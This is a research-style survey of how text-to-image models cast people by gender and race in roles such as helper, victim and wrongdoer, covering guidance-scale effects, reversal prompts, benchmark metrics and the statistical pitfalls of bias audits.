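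An earlier experiment points to a more basic weakness. In *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained SDXL on 80 pictures of cats chasing dogs and 80 of dogs chasing cats. When they then asked for cats chasing mice and mice chasing cats, the model got only 3 of 30 pictures right in each direction. With a bull and a man, it got 4 of 30 right in one direction and 5 of 30 in the other. Some pictures reversed the roles, some left out one of the figures, and others showed no chase. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the model didn't understand the relation, and that unbalanced data was not the core problem.

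Their result doesn't refute crowding out, because a balanced set of cats and dogs leaves the model's original surplus of cats chasing mice in place. But crowding out predicts that the common direction should work, and it failed as often as the reverse. SDXL may have represented chasing poorly and also fallen back on a strong default.

Current models are much better at drawing actions in general. On *UniGenBench++* (2025), a broad test of how well models follow prompts, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 94 out of 100 for actions that involve contact, while the older Stable Image Ultra scored 52. The test doesn't compare an action with its reverse, so a model could score in the nineties and still draw a woman feeding a baby when the prompt asks for the baby to feed her. It is therefore unclear how much of the problem reported in RoleBench remains.

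### Requests that contradict a social stereotype

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about social groups in *IMPLICIT-Bench*. They wrote 1,831 sets of three prompts, with each set describing one scene. One prompt left a trait open, one specified the stereotype and one specified its opposite. Alibaba's Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and still drew a man in every sample when the prompt specified a woman mover.

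Dai and colleagues generated three pictures per prompt and grouped the scenes by how often the open version of the prompt produced the stereotype. In scenes where all three open pictures showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype and 54% of requests for its opposite. It drew the stereotype in 31% of the pictures for those opposite requests. In scenes where none of the open pictures showed the stereotype, requests for the opposite produced it in 2.8% of pictures.

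The success rate of the opposite requests did not fall as the default got stronger. It was about 38% in scenes with no default and about 53% in the others, perhaps because some traits in the no-default group are hard to draw at all. Failed pictures mostly showed neither trait when there was no default, but mostly showed the stereotype when the default was strong. The problem was worse in Stable Diffusion 3, which drew the stereotype in 48% of the pictures that were supposed to contradict it.

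Crowding out predicts this pattern, but the pattern is a correlation, and Dai and colleagues chose scenes in which Qwen-Image already tended to produce the stereotype. GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 had stereotyped defaults about as strong as Qwen-Image's, but they were tested only on the open prompts, so we don't know whether their defaults also override explicit requests.

### A Black doctor and a white child

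Role collapse offers an explanation for why Midjourney 5.1 almost never drew a Black doctor treating a white child in 2023. It would work like this:

1. The training pictures include many white doctors treating Black children, and few Black doctors treating white ones.
2. The model learns to associate the words "doctor", "child", "Black" and "white" with the common arrangement.
3. The reversal prompt contains all the same words, so the common arrangement fits everything in it except who is which colour.
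4. The model draws a white doctor treating a Black child.

This is an inference, because RoleBench did not test reversals of race or gender. The first step is plausible but unproven. The swap is also different, because in RoleBench the cat and the mouse trade roles, while here the doctor still treats the child and only their skin colours are switched.

The bigger difficulty is that Midjourney drew the white doctor that the fourth step predicts in only about 6% of the pictures. It typically made both the doctor and the child Black.

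A rival explanation, attribute misbinding, fits the pictures with two Black people better. An image model has to connect each descriptive word to the right figure, but every region of the picture draws on the whole prompt as it forms. "Black" can therefore affect the child's face as well as the doctor's and make both figures Black. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön call this blending "semantic leakage" and consider it the main cause of bias in pictures of several people.

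Leakage is a less convincing explanation for the results of the Paired Stereotype Test. It should make the two people in an image more alike, but DALL-E 3's pairs divided more sharply by gender than its portraits did. The failures with doctors and children may therefore have a different cause from the pairing of a male CEO with a female assistant.

Misbinding also can't explain why Qwen-Image drew a man when asked for a woman mover, since the prompt mentions no one else "woman" could apply to. Evidently, a strong default can override a description even when the prompt mentions only one person.

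Other evidence on misbinding is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that models in 2024 handled swapped colours far better than other changes of word order, with many scoring above 0.4 out of 1 on colours and below 0.1 on most other categories. That makes a simple mix-up of colour words less likely, but "Black" and "white" describe people in these prompts, and a model may treat them differently from the colours of objects.

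Newer models also seem to attach descriptions to the right person more reliably. In the *UniGenBench++* feature matching category, which seems closest to this skill, Nano Banana Pro scored 91 and Stable Image Ultra 47. If current models still fail at reversal prompts, misbinding is less likely to be the reason. The later Midjourney experiment, in which the doctor turned white and the children turned Black, also fits role collapse better because it shows the full swap.

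The setting could matter too. The 2023 prompts asked for "Black African doctors" and "suffering" children, and a model that places the scene in an African village may make the children Black even if it attaches every word to the right person. The explanations can also combine. Weak binding can leave the child's appearance open, and the training data then fills it in.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

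An experiment could compare the reversal prompt with other prompts for which role collapse and misbinding predict different results. The prompts should leave out "African" and "suffering" and set every medical scene in the same ordinary hospital, so that the setting can't determine the child's appearance. The experiment should also check that the model can draw each person alone.

| Prompt | Role collapse predicts | Misbinding predicts |
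|---|---|---|
| **A white doctor treats a Black child** | Almost always correct | Errors about as often as in the reversal |
| **A Black man and a white man wait for a bus** | Few errors, as neither is helping | Errors remain common |
| **A doctor in a green coat treats a child in an orange coat** | Few errors, as neither casting is common | Errors remain common |
| **A doctor and a child whose faces come from reference photos** | The model still tends to swap them | Fewer errors, as no colour words can spread |

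The type of error matters as much as the number of errors. A white doctor with a Black child is evidence of role collapse, while two Black people or two white people point to misbinding. An audit that records only whether each picture is correct can't distinguish these errors.

Suppose the generator gets the reversed casting wrong in 60 of 100 pictures and the usual casting wrong in 5 of 100. General trouble with attaching colour words to the right person could then explain only a small part of the failures. If it got the usual casting wrong 55 times, that general trouble would be the better explanation. "Black" might also spread to the other person more easily than "white" does, which would make one casting harder than the other even if role stereotypes played no part. In that case, the white man would also turn Black more often than the Black man turned white in the bus stop pictures, where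 there is no helper, victim or wrongdoer.

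## How the guidance scale shifts who appears in a role

The guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers a diffusion model, can change the mix of people in the images even when the model, the wording and the random seeds stay the same. Research on this effect mostly measures gender in pictures of people with a given job, with a little on race, so applying the findings to helpers, victims and wrongdoers is an inference.

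### Two estimates at every step

Most diffusion models use classifier-free guidance, a method that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, describe. During training, the program drops the caption from some of the pictures at random, so the same network learns to estimate noise both with a caption and without one. During generation, the network makes both estimates at each step, and the program combines them using the guidance scale, w:

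guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

At w = 0 the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 the estimates without the prompt cancel out, which leaves the ordinary estimate with the prompt. Above 1, the program exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes. (Ho and Salimans number the scale differently, so their 0 is 1 here.)

People use guidance scales well above 1 because the pictures look better and match the prompt more closely. Higher scales also make the pictures less varied, as Ho and Salimans found. The default scale is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2.

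In an idealized account, the program generates a picture x with a probability proportional to

p(x) × p(prompt | x)^w

Here p(x) is the probability of the picture without a prompt, and p(prompt | x) measures how well the prompt fits the picture. Because w is an exponent, a slight difference in fit can have a large effect.

Suppose that without a prompt, 60% of the people a model draws belong to group A and 40% to group B, and that the prompt fits pictures of A 1.2 times as well as pictures of B. A's share is then

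0.6 × 1.2^w / (0.6 × 1.2^w + 0.4)

A's share is then 64% at w = 1, 79% at w = 5 and 85% at w = 7.5. If the prompt fitted B 1.2 times as well instead, A's share would fall to 56% at w = 1 and 38% at w = 5. Raising w favors whichever group the prompt fits better, which can make the larger group the minority.

This calculation assumes that the prompt fits every picture within a group equally well, which is unrealistic. Suppose every picture of A scores 1 for fit, while half the pictures of B score 0.5 and the other half 1.5. The average is 1 for both groups, so A's share is still 60% at w = 1. But at w = 5, each picture in the better-fitting half of B counts about 7.6 times as much as a picture of A, and A's share drops to 28%.

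### Model bias and guidance bias

*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the total bias in a model's pictures into two parts. Model bias is the gap between a group's target share and its actual share at a chosen reference scale. Guidance bias is the further change when someone uses a different scale. If the target is 50% women, and a model draws 40% women at the reference scale and 25% at the user's scale, the model bias is −10 percentage points, the guidance bias is −15 and the total is −25.

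They measured this with portraits of people in 33 jobs, using three models at five guidance scales each. They varied the scale from 1 to 5 on a small open version of FLUX.2. For the average job, the share of women was 15.9 percentage points higher at the scale that produced the most women than at the scale that produced the fewest.

Kim and colleagues also worked out a condition under which guidance does not change the group ratios. At every noise level, each group must have the same average fit to the prompt and the same spread of good and bad fits. The split in group B above shows why equal averages aren't enough. They proved the result for the idealized distribution, but for the pictures that the sampling process actually generates, their proof covers only a simplified mathematical case.

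Their method, StayFair, approximates this condition by changing the empty prompt. The text encoder turns even an empty prompt into numbers, and StayFair shifts these numbers towards "male" or "female" by an amount chosen for the main prompt. Since the formula subtracts the estimate without the prompt, shifting that estimate towards men makes guidance favour men less. Kim and colleagues searched for the shift that kept the share of women nearly the same at the lowest and highest scales.

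On FLUX.2 this reduced the variation from 15.9 points to 8.4, and the pictures looked about as good and matched their prompts about as well. An older form of guidance uses a separate classifier, which can be trained directly towards the condition. This training reduced the variation from 20.6 points to 3.5 for pictures of smiling people, and from 39.2 to 12.4 for people with blond hair.

Stabilizing the shares does not make them equal. At the guidance scale where each job was most skewed, the share of women on FLUX.2 was on average still 36 points from half with StayFair, compared with 44.3 without it. A 36-point gap means that about 86 of every 100 people shown are of one gender. In an audit across scales by Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Stable Diffusion 1.5 with StayFair still failed a test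 of equal shares for lawyers and librarians.

### Why guidance favours men more often

Kim and colleagues then compared images of 25 jobs at the lowest and highest scales with American workforce statistics, using four prompts per job. On FLUX.2, a higher scale increased the share of men in 50 of 52 cases (96.2%) for jobs held mostly by men, but increased the share of women in only 19 of 48 cases (39.6%) for jobs held mostly by women. The increases averaged 18.2 points for men and 13.1 for women. On Stable Diffusion 3, the gap between the two groups of jobs was much smaller, with increases in 75.0% of cases for men and 70.8% for women.

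Some of these majorities are very slim. Women are 50.7% of photographers and men are 50.6% of scientists, so the categories don't cleanly separate jobs with strong gender stereotypes. But slim majorities occur in both categories, and they seem unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one on FLUX.2.

Kim and colleagues' explanation is that both newer models seem to draw more women than men without a prompt. Guidance magnifies the difference between pictures made with a prompt and those made without one. The share of women in a job's portraits can therefore fall as the scale rises, even if most of the portraits show women at first.

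The turning point was about 63% women on FLUX.2. As a hypothetical example, suppose that this is the share without a prompt, and that a job's portraits are 55% women at a guidance scale of 1. The prompt has lowered the share of women, so by the idealized formula a scale of 5 would lower it further, to about 24%, turning a majority of women into a majority of men. A job that starts at 75% women would rise to about 97%.

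Kim and colleagues tested the explanation by shifting the empty prompt towards men. The turning point moved from 63% to 50% on FLUX.2 and from 61% to 52% on Stable Diffusion 3. The gap in amplification between the two sides of the turning point shrank from 8.2 points to 4.7 on FLUX.2 and from 3.8 to 0.3 on Stable Diffusion 3. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the suspected cause and measured the effect, but more than half of the gap remained on FLUX.2.

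It isn't clear why the models would draw more women without a prompt. The training data for both models is secret, but Kim and colleagues suggest the developers may have rebalanced it. If so, an attempt to include more women could have led to more men in images made at the guidance scales people use. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose training data probably contained more men, the turning point was below 50% women.

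### Corrected models at other scales

Developers usually correct a model's gender balance at one guidance scale, and the correction may not hold at others. Kim and colleagues tested two corrected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Developers had retrained part of the model for one version, and Kim and colleagues edited the layers that connect the text to the picture for the other. Both corrections targeted a scale of 7.5. Between scales of 2.5 and 12.5, the share of women for the average job varied by 19.3 percentage points in the retrained version and 13.2 in the edited one. StayFair reduced the variation to 9.4 and 7.6 points, respectively.

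Correcting the models at more scales was less effective. When Kim and colleagues used random scales during retraining, variation fell from 19.3 points to 12.0, but the average distance from an equal split rose from 14.1 points to 16.5. When they used a separate edited model for each scale, variation reached 30.6 points because each edit left a different skew.

Another approach, Fair Diffusion, assigns a gender to each picture and steers generation towards it. The steering lost its effect at high guidance scales, where the guidance from the prompt outweighed it.

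Detailed prompts can undo a correction too. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for natural-sounding prompts that never mentioned gender but produced mostly one gender. On a corrected version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, these prompts produced up to 76% men. They didn't test different guidance scales, but added details could make a prompt fit one group better than another, and guidance would then magnify the difference.

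### The number of steps

The guidance scale is one of several settings of the sampler, the procedure that turns noise into a picture. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained models on deliberately skewed data, including a set of faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The generated pictures were more skewed than the training data at high guidance scales, and less skewed at low scales with few sampling steps.

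Roos and colleagues tested the guidance scale only on these small models. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 they instead varied the number of steps, from 6 to 250, with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". As the number rose, the share of men increased from 94.9% to 98.7%, and the share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, a drop of about three quarters. Picture quality stopped improving well before the skew stopped growing, so a moderate number of steps might limit the skew with little loss of quality.

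A sampler with few steps may make numerical errors early on, which lead it to rarer kinds of pictures. Some samplers also add fresh noise during generation. In a test on coloured digits, this noise affected the skew only in the middle of the process, which suggests that the biased feature is settled then. With a standard sampler, though, changing the number of steps did not amplify the bias in the faces.

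### Exceptions and other explanations

A higher guidance scale does not always favour the majority. Kim and colleagues found that in some jobs, the share of women moved closer to half as the scale rose. The effect on race was even less predictable. On Stable Diffusion 3, the largest racial group grew at a smaller group's expense for "author", but the reverse happened for "singer" and "scientist". For "photographer", two groups grew at the same time.

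Group size is a poor guide to which way guidance shifts the output, as an experiment with coloured digits shows. Kim and colleagues trained an image model on digits that were each more often red or more often green. They guided it either with a classifier trained on the same data or with one trained on data with the colours reversed. Its output shifted in opposite directions under the two classifiers. When they used classifier-free guidance instead, about two thirds of the shift happened between the two lowest scales. If text-to-image models behave similarly, lowering the scale slightly from a high default may change little.

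Guidance may also reduce variety in ways that the idealized formula leaves out. Several theoretical papers, including *What does guidance do?* (2024), examine how the pictures it produces differ from those the formula predicts. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) predicts mathematically that guidance concentrates pictures around the one the model would generate from zero noise. Pfrommer and colleagues checked this on FLUX.2 klein with prompts whose pictures split almost evenly at w = 1, for example between subjects facing left and right. As they raised the scale, the kind of picture that matched the zero-noise one became more common, although the other kind never disappeared. They didn't test gender or race, but a near-even split between men and women could shift in the same way.

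Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, attribute the loss of variety to when guidance is strong. They argue that strong guidance in the earliest steps draws every picture towards the average for the prompt, where the most common type has the advantage. Rarer types remain possible later, but by then few pictures are close enough to become one. Their experiments confirmed that strong early guidance reduces variety overall, while strong late guidance mainly reduces variety in the details. Changing the scale during generation might therefore preserve rarer groups, but they didn't test this on people's gender or race either.

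If the only rule were that the most common type always gains, the turning point for gender would be 50%. The turning points of 61% and 63% fit the comparison with unprompted pictures better, though both mechanisms could operate at once.

Researchers also dispute how much models amplify the bias in their training data. Roos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which much of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion came from comparing short test prompts with more detailed training captions. Some amplification remained after the researchers corrected for this difference. The difference matters less for tests that vary only the guidance scale, since they compare pictures made with the same prompt.

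The choice of scale can also affect comparisons between models. Gupta and Brown ran four versions of Stable Diffusion at a scale of 7.5 and found that 81% of the people in SDXL's pictures were men, compared with 70% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Kim and colleagues found that, in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the share of women in the average job varied by about 10 points between scales of 1.5 and 7.5. The 11-point gap between the two models might therefore be wider or narrower at another scale.

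### From jobs to helpers and wrongdoers

The 33 jobs included helpers such as doctors, nurses and firefighters, but each prompt asked for only one person, and none asked for a victim or a wrongdoer. The formula applies to any prompt, so the scale probably also affects the faces a model draws for "a thug" or "a volunteer". The direction of the effect is harder to predict. If a prompt for a criminal raises the share of men above the share in unprompted pictures, a higher scale should raise it further. The mixed results on race make even that kind of prediction risky for skin tone.

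A higher guidance scale could change who appears as a helper without changing role-level bias. If it raised men's share of both helpers and dependents from 60% to 79%, men and women would still be equally likely to be the helper. Role-level bias would grow only if guidance changed the gender mix of helpers and dependents differently, and none of these studies tested that.

For reversal prompts, a higher scale could make the correct casting either more or less common. Suppose that without a prompt, a model's pictures of a doctor and a child show the usual casting nine times as often as the reverse. If the reversal prompt fits the correct picture 1.5 times as well as the usual one, the idealized formula predicts the correct casting in 14% of pictures at w = 1 and 46% at w = 5. If role collapse makes the prompt fit the correct picture only 0.9 times as well, the share falls from 9% at w = 1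 to 6% at w = 5. Raising the scale would therefore help to show whether a model's errors come from a strong default that outweighs a correctly interpreted prompt, or from misinterpreting who does what.

Anyone can run this test on an open model, but users of many commercial services cannot see or set the guidance scale. Gupta and Brown listed the scale for all four Stable Diffusion versions but only the picture size for OpenAI's GPT-image-1. If such a service starts drawing more male rescuers, an outsider can't tell whether the company has changed the model, the hidden instructions or the scale. Some systems may not have a scale to adjust. Developers also use guidance when they train one model to imitate another, so the second model could learn the skewed mix of people from the guided pictures.

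## How to measure role bias and where audits go wrong

Researchers have used six main kinds of prompt to test how image generators cast people, and a bias that shows up with one kind may not show up with another.

| Design | Example | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Role label alone** | "A thug" | Which faces go with a label | Who harms or helps whom |
| **Blank scene** | A nearby person reacts to someone struggling in a river | Who appears in each role by default | How groups behave if they rarely appear |
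| **Controlled prompt** | The same scene with "a female nearby person" | Whether a named group helps more or less often | The default casting |
| **Paired roles** | "One CEO on the left and one assistant on the right" | Who gets which of two unequal positions | Whether pairing caused the skew, unless the model also draws each person alone |
| **Reversal prompt** | A Black doctor treats a white child | Whether a model can draw the less usual casting | How often that casting appears unasked |
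| **Matched calm scene** | The same riverbank with nobody in danger | How far danger changes who appears | Who helps, since nobody needs help |

Suppose men make up 80% of the rescuers in a model's blank river scenes. The model may draw mostly men on riverbanks, in which case the calm scenes will be about 80% male too. It may draw more men when someone is in danger, although the women it draws help just as often as the men. Or it may draw a man and a woman on the bank and usually show the man going into the water. Only the last explanation is plainly a bias in roles. The most direct test is a prompt that puts one man and one woman on the bank and leaves open who enters the water.

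Blank prompts come closest to ordinary use, but they can produce too few people to compare. Tang and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each of their six emergencies. If one in each ten was blank, the seven models produced 420 pictures from blank prompts. Based on the published shares, only about 27 of those would show a dark-skinned bystander, and a helping rate based on 27 people could easily be off by 18 percentage points. Controlled prompts fix the shortage, but naming a group can also change other parts of the picture.

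### BiasIG and its two kinds of skew

*BiasIG* covers both blank prompts and prompts that name a group. Its 47,040 prompts describe 179 occupations, 12 pairs of opposite traits such as rich and poor, and 11 kinds of social relation. It tests eight open models from before 2025, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, with eight pictures per prompt.

They call a skew implicit if it appears when the prompt leaves the group open, as in "a nurse". Explicit bias is a failure to draw the group that the prompt names, as in "a male nurse". The explicit score is the share of pictures that show the requested group. The implicit score compares the generated shares with a reference distribution:

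implicit score = 100 × ½ × (cosine similarity of the two sets of shares + 1)

A perfect match scores 100, but a bad mismatch can also score high. Shares can't be negative, so no model can score below 50. A model that drew only men would score 85 against an even reference. The eight models scored between 82 and 89 for sex, race and age combined, but those scores don't mean their pictures were close to the reference.

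The benchmark also has a "manifestation factor", which separates two ways of being biased. A model that draws the same group everywhere shows what the researchers call ignorance. A model that ties one group to good attributes and another to bad ones shows discrimination. The factor starts at 0.5 and moves towards 0 for ignorance or 1 for discrimination. For each pair of prompts, such as "a rich person" and "a poor person", the size of the move depends on

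α = (p − p′)² + (q − q′)²

Here p and q are a group's shares for the good and the bad prompt, and p′ and q′ are its reference shares. The full formula also weights each attribute. Suppose the reference is 50% for both prompts. If the group makes up 90% of the rich people a model draws and 20% of the poor people, one share is too high and the other too low, so α, which is 0.25, pushes the factor towards discrimination. If the group makes up 90% of the rich people and 80% of the poor people, α is again 0.25, but both shares are too high, so it pushes the factor towards ignorance.

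All eight models leaned towards discrimination, with factors between 0.63 and 0.66. The researchers take this as evidence that bias does not come only from a shortage of some groups in the training data, since a shortage alone should affect good and bad prompts alike.

The factor can also misclassify discrimination as ignorance. Suppose a group's reference share is 20%, but it makes up 95% of the rich people a model draws and 60% of the poor people. Both shares are too high, so the pair counts as ignorance despite the 35-point gap. This matters for white people because *BiasIG* takes its general reference shares from the world population, and they are a small minority of it. The idea would still suit moral roles well. An auditor could replace "rich" and "poor" with "a rescuer" and "an attacker", and check whether a group is overrepresented in both roles or only one.

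Every model struggled with social relations when the prompt named the groups. Models could draw a white husband with an East Asian wife but failed to draw an East Asian husband with a white wife, even though the prompts specified each person's position. A general tendency to mix up descriptions should affect both pictures, so failure in only one looks more like role collapse. However, this is an illustrated example, and husband and wife are not moral roles.

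In the benchmark, adding a race to a prompt also changed the gender mix of the images, which matters for both debiasing and auditing. When SDXL Turbo drew "a tennis player", 51% of the players were women. The share was 56% when the prompt specified a white player, 40% for Black, 35% for East Asian and 22% for South Asian. Inserting races into prompts to correct bias could therefore make the players more racially diverse but also more often male.

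The regional terms in Tang and colleagues' prompts, such as "East Asian", may have had the same side effect, so their skin-tone groups may differ in gender too. The effect on their results is probably small. If the share of men were 30 percentage points higher among dark-skinned bystanders than among light-skinned ones, men's higher rate of helping would add less than 2 points to the gap in helping rates, which was 4 points.

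The benchmark is weakest on pictures of several people. Its annotator model agreed with trained annotators on 97.9% of labels in 1,000 test pictures, but the trained annotators labelled only the main person in each. The test therefore didn't check the labels behind the benchmark's results on couples. The researchers describe the automatic labels as an approximation when a picture is ambiguous or shows several people.

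### Labels for two people at once

Wan and Chang measured how much harder pairs are than portraits for a machine. They asked BLIP, a vision-language model from 2022, for the gender of the person in a named job, and compared its answers with those of crowd workers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. BLIP scored 0.90 on portraits and 0.06 on pairs, even though they told it whether the person was on the left or the right. People agreed with one another about as well on pairs as on portraits.

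FairFace, a classifier that finds each face before labelling it, scored 0.83 on portraits and 0.89 on pairs. But Wan and Chang's prompts had placed the CEO on one side and the assistant on the other, so an auditor could tell whose face was whose. In a rescue scene with no fixed sides, a face classifier would label one man and one woman, and the auditor would still have to work out who was rescuing whom.

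Newer annotator models are far better at this. Tang and colleagues compared the majority vote of GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash with labels from four people on 400 pictures.

| Behaviour | Agreement with people | Difference between genders, in points |
|---|---|---|
| **Orientation** | 91.76% | 1.22 |
| **Physical intervention** | 90.89% | 0.48 |
| **Signals for help** | 89.69% | 0.10 |
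| **Reactions that don't help** | 85.68% | 2.81 |
| **Posture** | 82.96% | 9.19 |
| **Average** | 88.20% | 2.76 |

The two behaviours that count as helping have almost no gender difference, which makes the helping rates more trustworthy. The large gap for posture mainly affects the comparison of detailed actions, where some of the measured difference between men and women could come from the labelling. The table also leaves out agreement on who was in danger and who was the nearest bystander, though every other label depends on identifying these people correctly.

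Errors that affect all groups equally make a real gap look smaller. If annotators reversed one helping label in ten at random, a true gap of 10 points would shrink to 8. Errors that differ by group can create a gap where none exists. Suppose 65% of women and 65% of men help, but the annotators miss one helping woman in ten and one helping man in twenty. The audit would then report 58.5% for women and 61.8% for men, a gap more than half as large as the one Tang and colleagues found. Their agreement figures for intervention make such an error unlikely in their study, but an auditor has to rule out errors of this size.

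### Asking who acts

Many tests, including RoleBench, skip the labels and score how well a picture matches a sentence. This is riskier than it seems. *ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tested vision-language models on 192 generated pictures of a person in red and a person in blue, with one doing something to the other, such as bandaging, carrying, feeding or kicking. The set included versions of each action with the roles swapped.

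Each of the eight main models correctly identified which person was acting at least 99% of the time in scenes without chasing. In chasing scenes, accuracy ranged from 6% to 100%, probably because a still picture of two people running doesn't make clear who is chasing whom. This is a concern for RoleBench, whose best-known example is a cat chasing a mouse.

Some of the same models did far worse when asked whether a sentence described the picture correctly. LLaVA-OneVision-7B almost always answered yes, so its accuracy was near chance. Qwen3-VL-8B identified the actor in 99% of the pictures and understood the Japanese sentences perfectly on their own. When it had to compare the two, it was right on only 63% of the sentences that put the actor first. MiniCPM-V-4.5 was right on only 6% to 11% of the German, Turkish and Bangla sentences that mentioned the person acted on before the actor. The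 larger Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect throughout.

Telling the models to identify both actors before answering did not reliably help. Abtahi and Maksud instead asked about the picture and the sentence separately and compared the answers outside the model. An auditor can likewise ask "Which person is carrying the other?" and check the answer against the prompt, rather than asking whether the picture matches "a woman carrying a man".

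Violent scenes are harder for models to judge. *A³Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models multiple-choice questions about 2,683 short video clips, most of them showing aggression. The models scored below 50% and often mistook victims or bystanders for aggressors, apparently because they tended to pick whoever stood out most. People had little difficulty, disagreeing about who attacked whom in fewer than 5% of the clips they cross-checked. Clean generated pictures should be easier for models, because the test's wrong options were designed to be tempting and real footage can be blurry.

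If an annotator model tends to label whoever stands out as the attacker, a generator that usually places the darker-skinned man in the foreground could seem to cast him as the attacker more often than it does. Baker and colleagues kept race and gender out of their questions, so their results can't show whether the mistakes affect some groups more than others.

### Do annotator models see crime in a face?

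Several studies suggest that vision-language models infer character and need from appearance. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited the faces in photographs of people at work and kept the clothes, pose and background the same. They showed five models two versions of a photograph at a time and asked which person the user would feel more comfortable approaching. The models tended to choose women, while the ranking by race varied from model to model. This preference could make a model more likely to label a man as the attacker in an unclear case, although preferring to approach women is not the same as labelling men as attackers.

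*VIGNETTE* (2025) found that models more often associated disabled, older, Black and Asian people with struggling, which could overrepresent those groups as dependents and victims. The models also associated handsome people and police officers with struggling, so not every association follows a familiar stereotype. In one case in *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025), a model labeled an African man "Criminal" and justified the label by calling his photograph a "mugshot". *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) used generated scenes that differed only in the person's gender and skin tone, and found gender bias in answers about people's jobs and racial bias in answers about their social status.

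The evidence on visible actions is more reassuring, though mixed. In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) changed only the skin tone of a moving figure. One video's label switched from "cartwheeling" to "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art, but this single example doesn't show how often labels change. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) measured how accurately four models recognised actions and found little variation between demographic groups, with standard deviations below 2.3%.

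None of these studies asked an annotator model to label helpers and wrongdoers in generated pictures with the faces swapped. Until someone does, the safest approach is to ask about visible acts, such as whether a hand holds a knife or grips another person's wrist, because asking "Who is the criminal?" can lead the model to judge the face. An auditor could also use Chen and colleagues' method to swap the two faces in a sample of pictures and count how often the label moves with the face instead of staying with the act.

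### Pictures missing from the count

Audits also go wrong in choosing which pictures to leave out. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven automatic gender detectors with human labels on 6,000 pictures from three models. People couldn't assign a gender in about 12% of the pictures, because these showed several people, nobody or no clear face. Many detectors labelled such pictures anyway. One detector had a filter for them, but it also discarded 81% of the clear pictures, and the detector overstated one model's bias by 27%.

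Lyu and colleagues built a better detector, which keeps only pictures with exactly one clear face. Its results came within about 1% of the true bias. It works well for portraits, but it would discard nearly every picture that matters to a role audit. It would also keep a picture of a rescue in which the victim's face is under water, and count only the rescuer.

Refusals can reverse an audit's result. Before settling on the wording of their main experiment, Datta and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for an edit to make the person look criminal or innocent. When the edit specified a Black identity, 79.3% of the "criminal" requests were refused, against 17.3% of the "innocent" ones. At those rates, 100 requests of each kind would produce about 21 pictures of Black "criminals" and 83 of Black "innocents". An auditor who counted only finished pictures might conclude that the model linked Black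 people with innocence, even though the difference came from a safeguard.

The same early prompt also added props. A classifier could tell the "criminal" pictures from the "innocent" ones with about 97% accuracy, but many of the criminals had booking placards or mugshot backgrounds, which alone would have been enough to identify them. Datta and colleagues therefore told the models to leave these out. In scenes of help, a stethoscope or a high-visibility vest could similarly mislead an annotator model into labelling someone as the helper, whatever they are doing.

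### Is a gap of six points more than chance?

In the emergency audit's controlled prompts, women helped in 55.64% of cases and men in 61.50%. Tang and colleagues don't give the number of people behind each rate, and that number decides whether the gap could be chance. If one of the ten prompts per emergency asked for a woman and one for a man, each gender had 6 × 10 × 7 = 420 pictures. The standard error of the difference between two rates is

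√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is the overall rate and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Here it is 3.4 points, so the gap of 5.86 points is 1.72 standard errors wide. Two groups with no real difference would produce a gap at least that wide about 8.5% of the time, which falls short of the usual 5% threshold.

The true groups are probably larger, because the audit sorted people by how they looked, and prompts about age or region also produced men and women. About 540 people of each gender would be enough to reach the threshold. On the other hand, pictures from the same prompt and model tend to resemble one another, so ten of them hold less information than ten unrelated pictures. The usual correction divides the number of pictures by

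1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of pictures per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten pictures and a correlation of only 0.1, 420 pictures count as about 221. The gap in helping is therefore plausible but unproven. The finding that men were 85.67% of the people in danger is much safer, since even 221 pictures would leave a margin of less than 5 points.

Scores for individual models are less reliable. Under the same assumption, each model had 60 pictures per gender. If men and women both helped 60% of the time, chance alone would produce an average help bias score of about 3, and a score above 7.3 one time in 20. Five of the seven models scored below 7.3 for gender. Qwen-Image-2 scored just above it at 7.64, which is weak evidence of bias because any of the seven models could have exceeded the threshold by chance. Only Seedream-5, at 22.54, was far above it. With four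 times as many pictures, the threshold would fall to about 3.7, and only GPT-Image-1.5 would be below it.

Even a very large benchmark can have too few pictures of any one scene to measure bias in that scene. *BiasIG* reports that one picture per prompt gave nearly the same overall results as eight, but those results average over thousands of prompts. For a single prompt, a model equally likely to cast either of two groups in a role would split eight pictures 6 to 2 or more unevenly 29% of the time.

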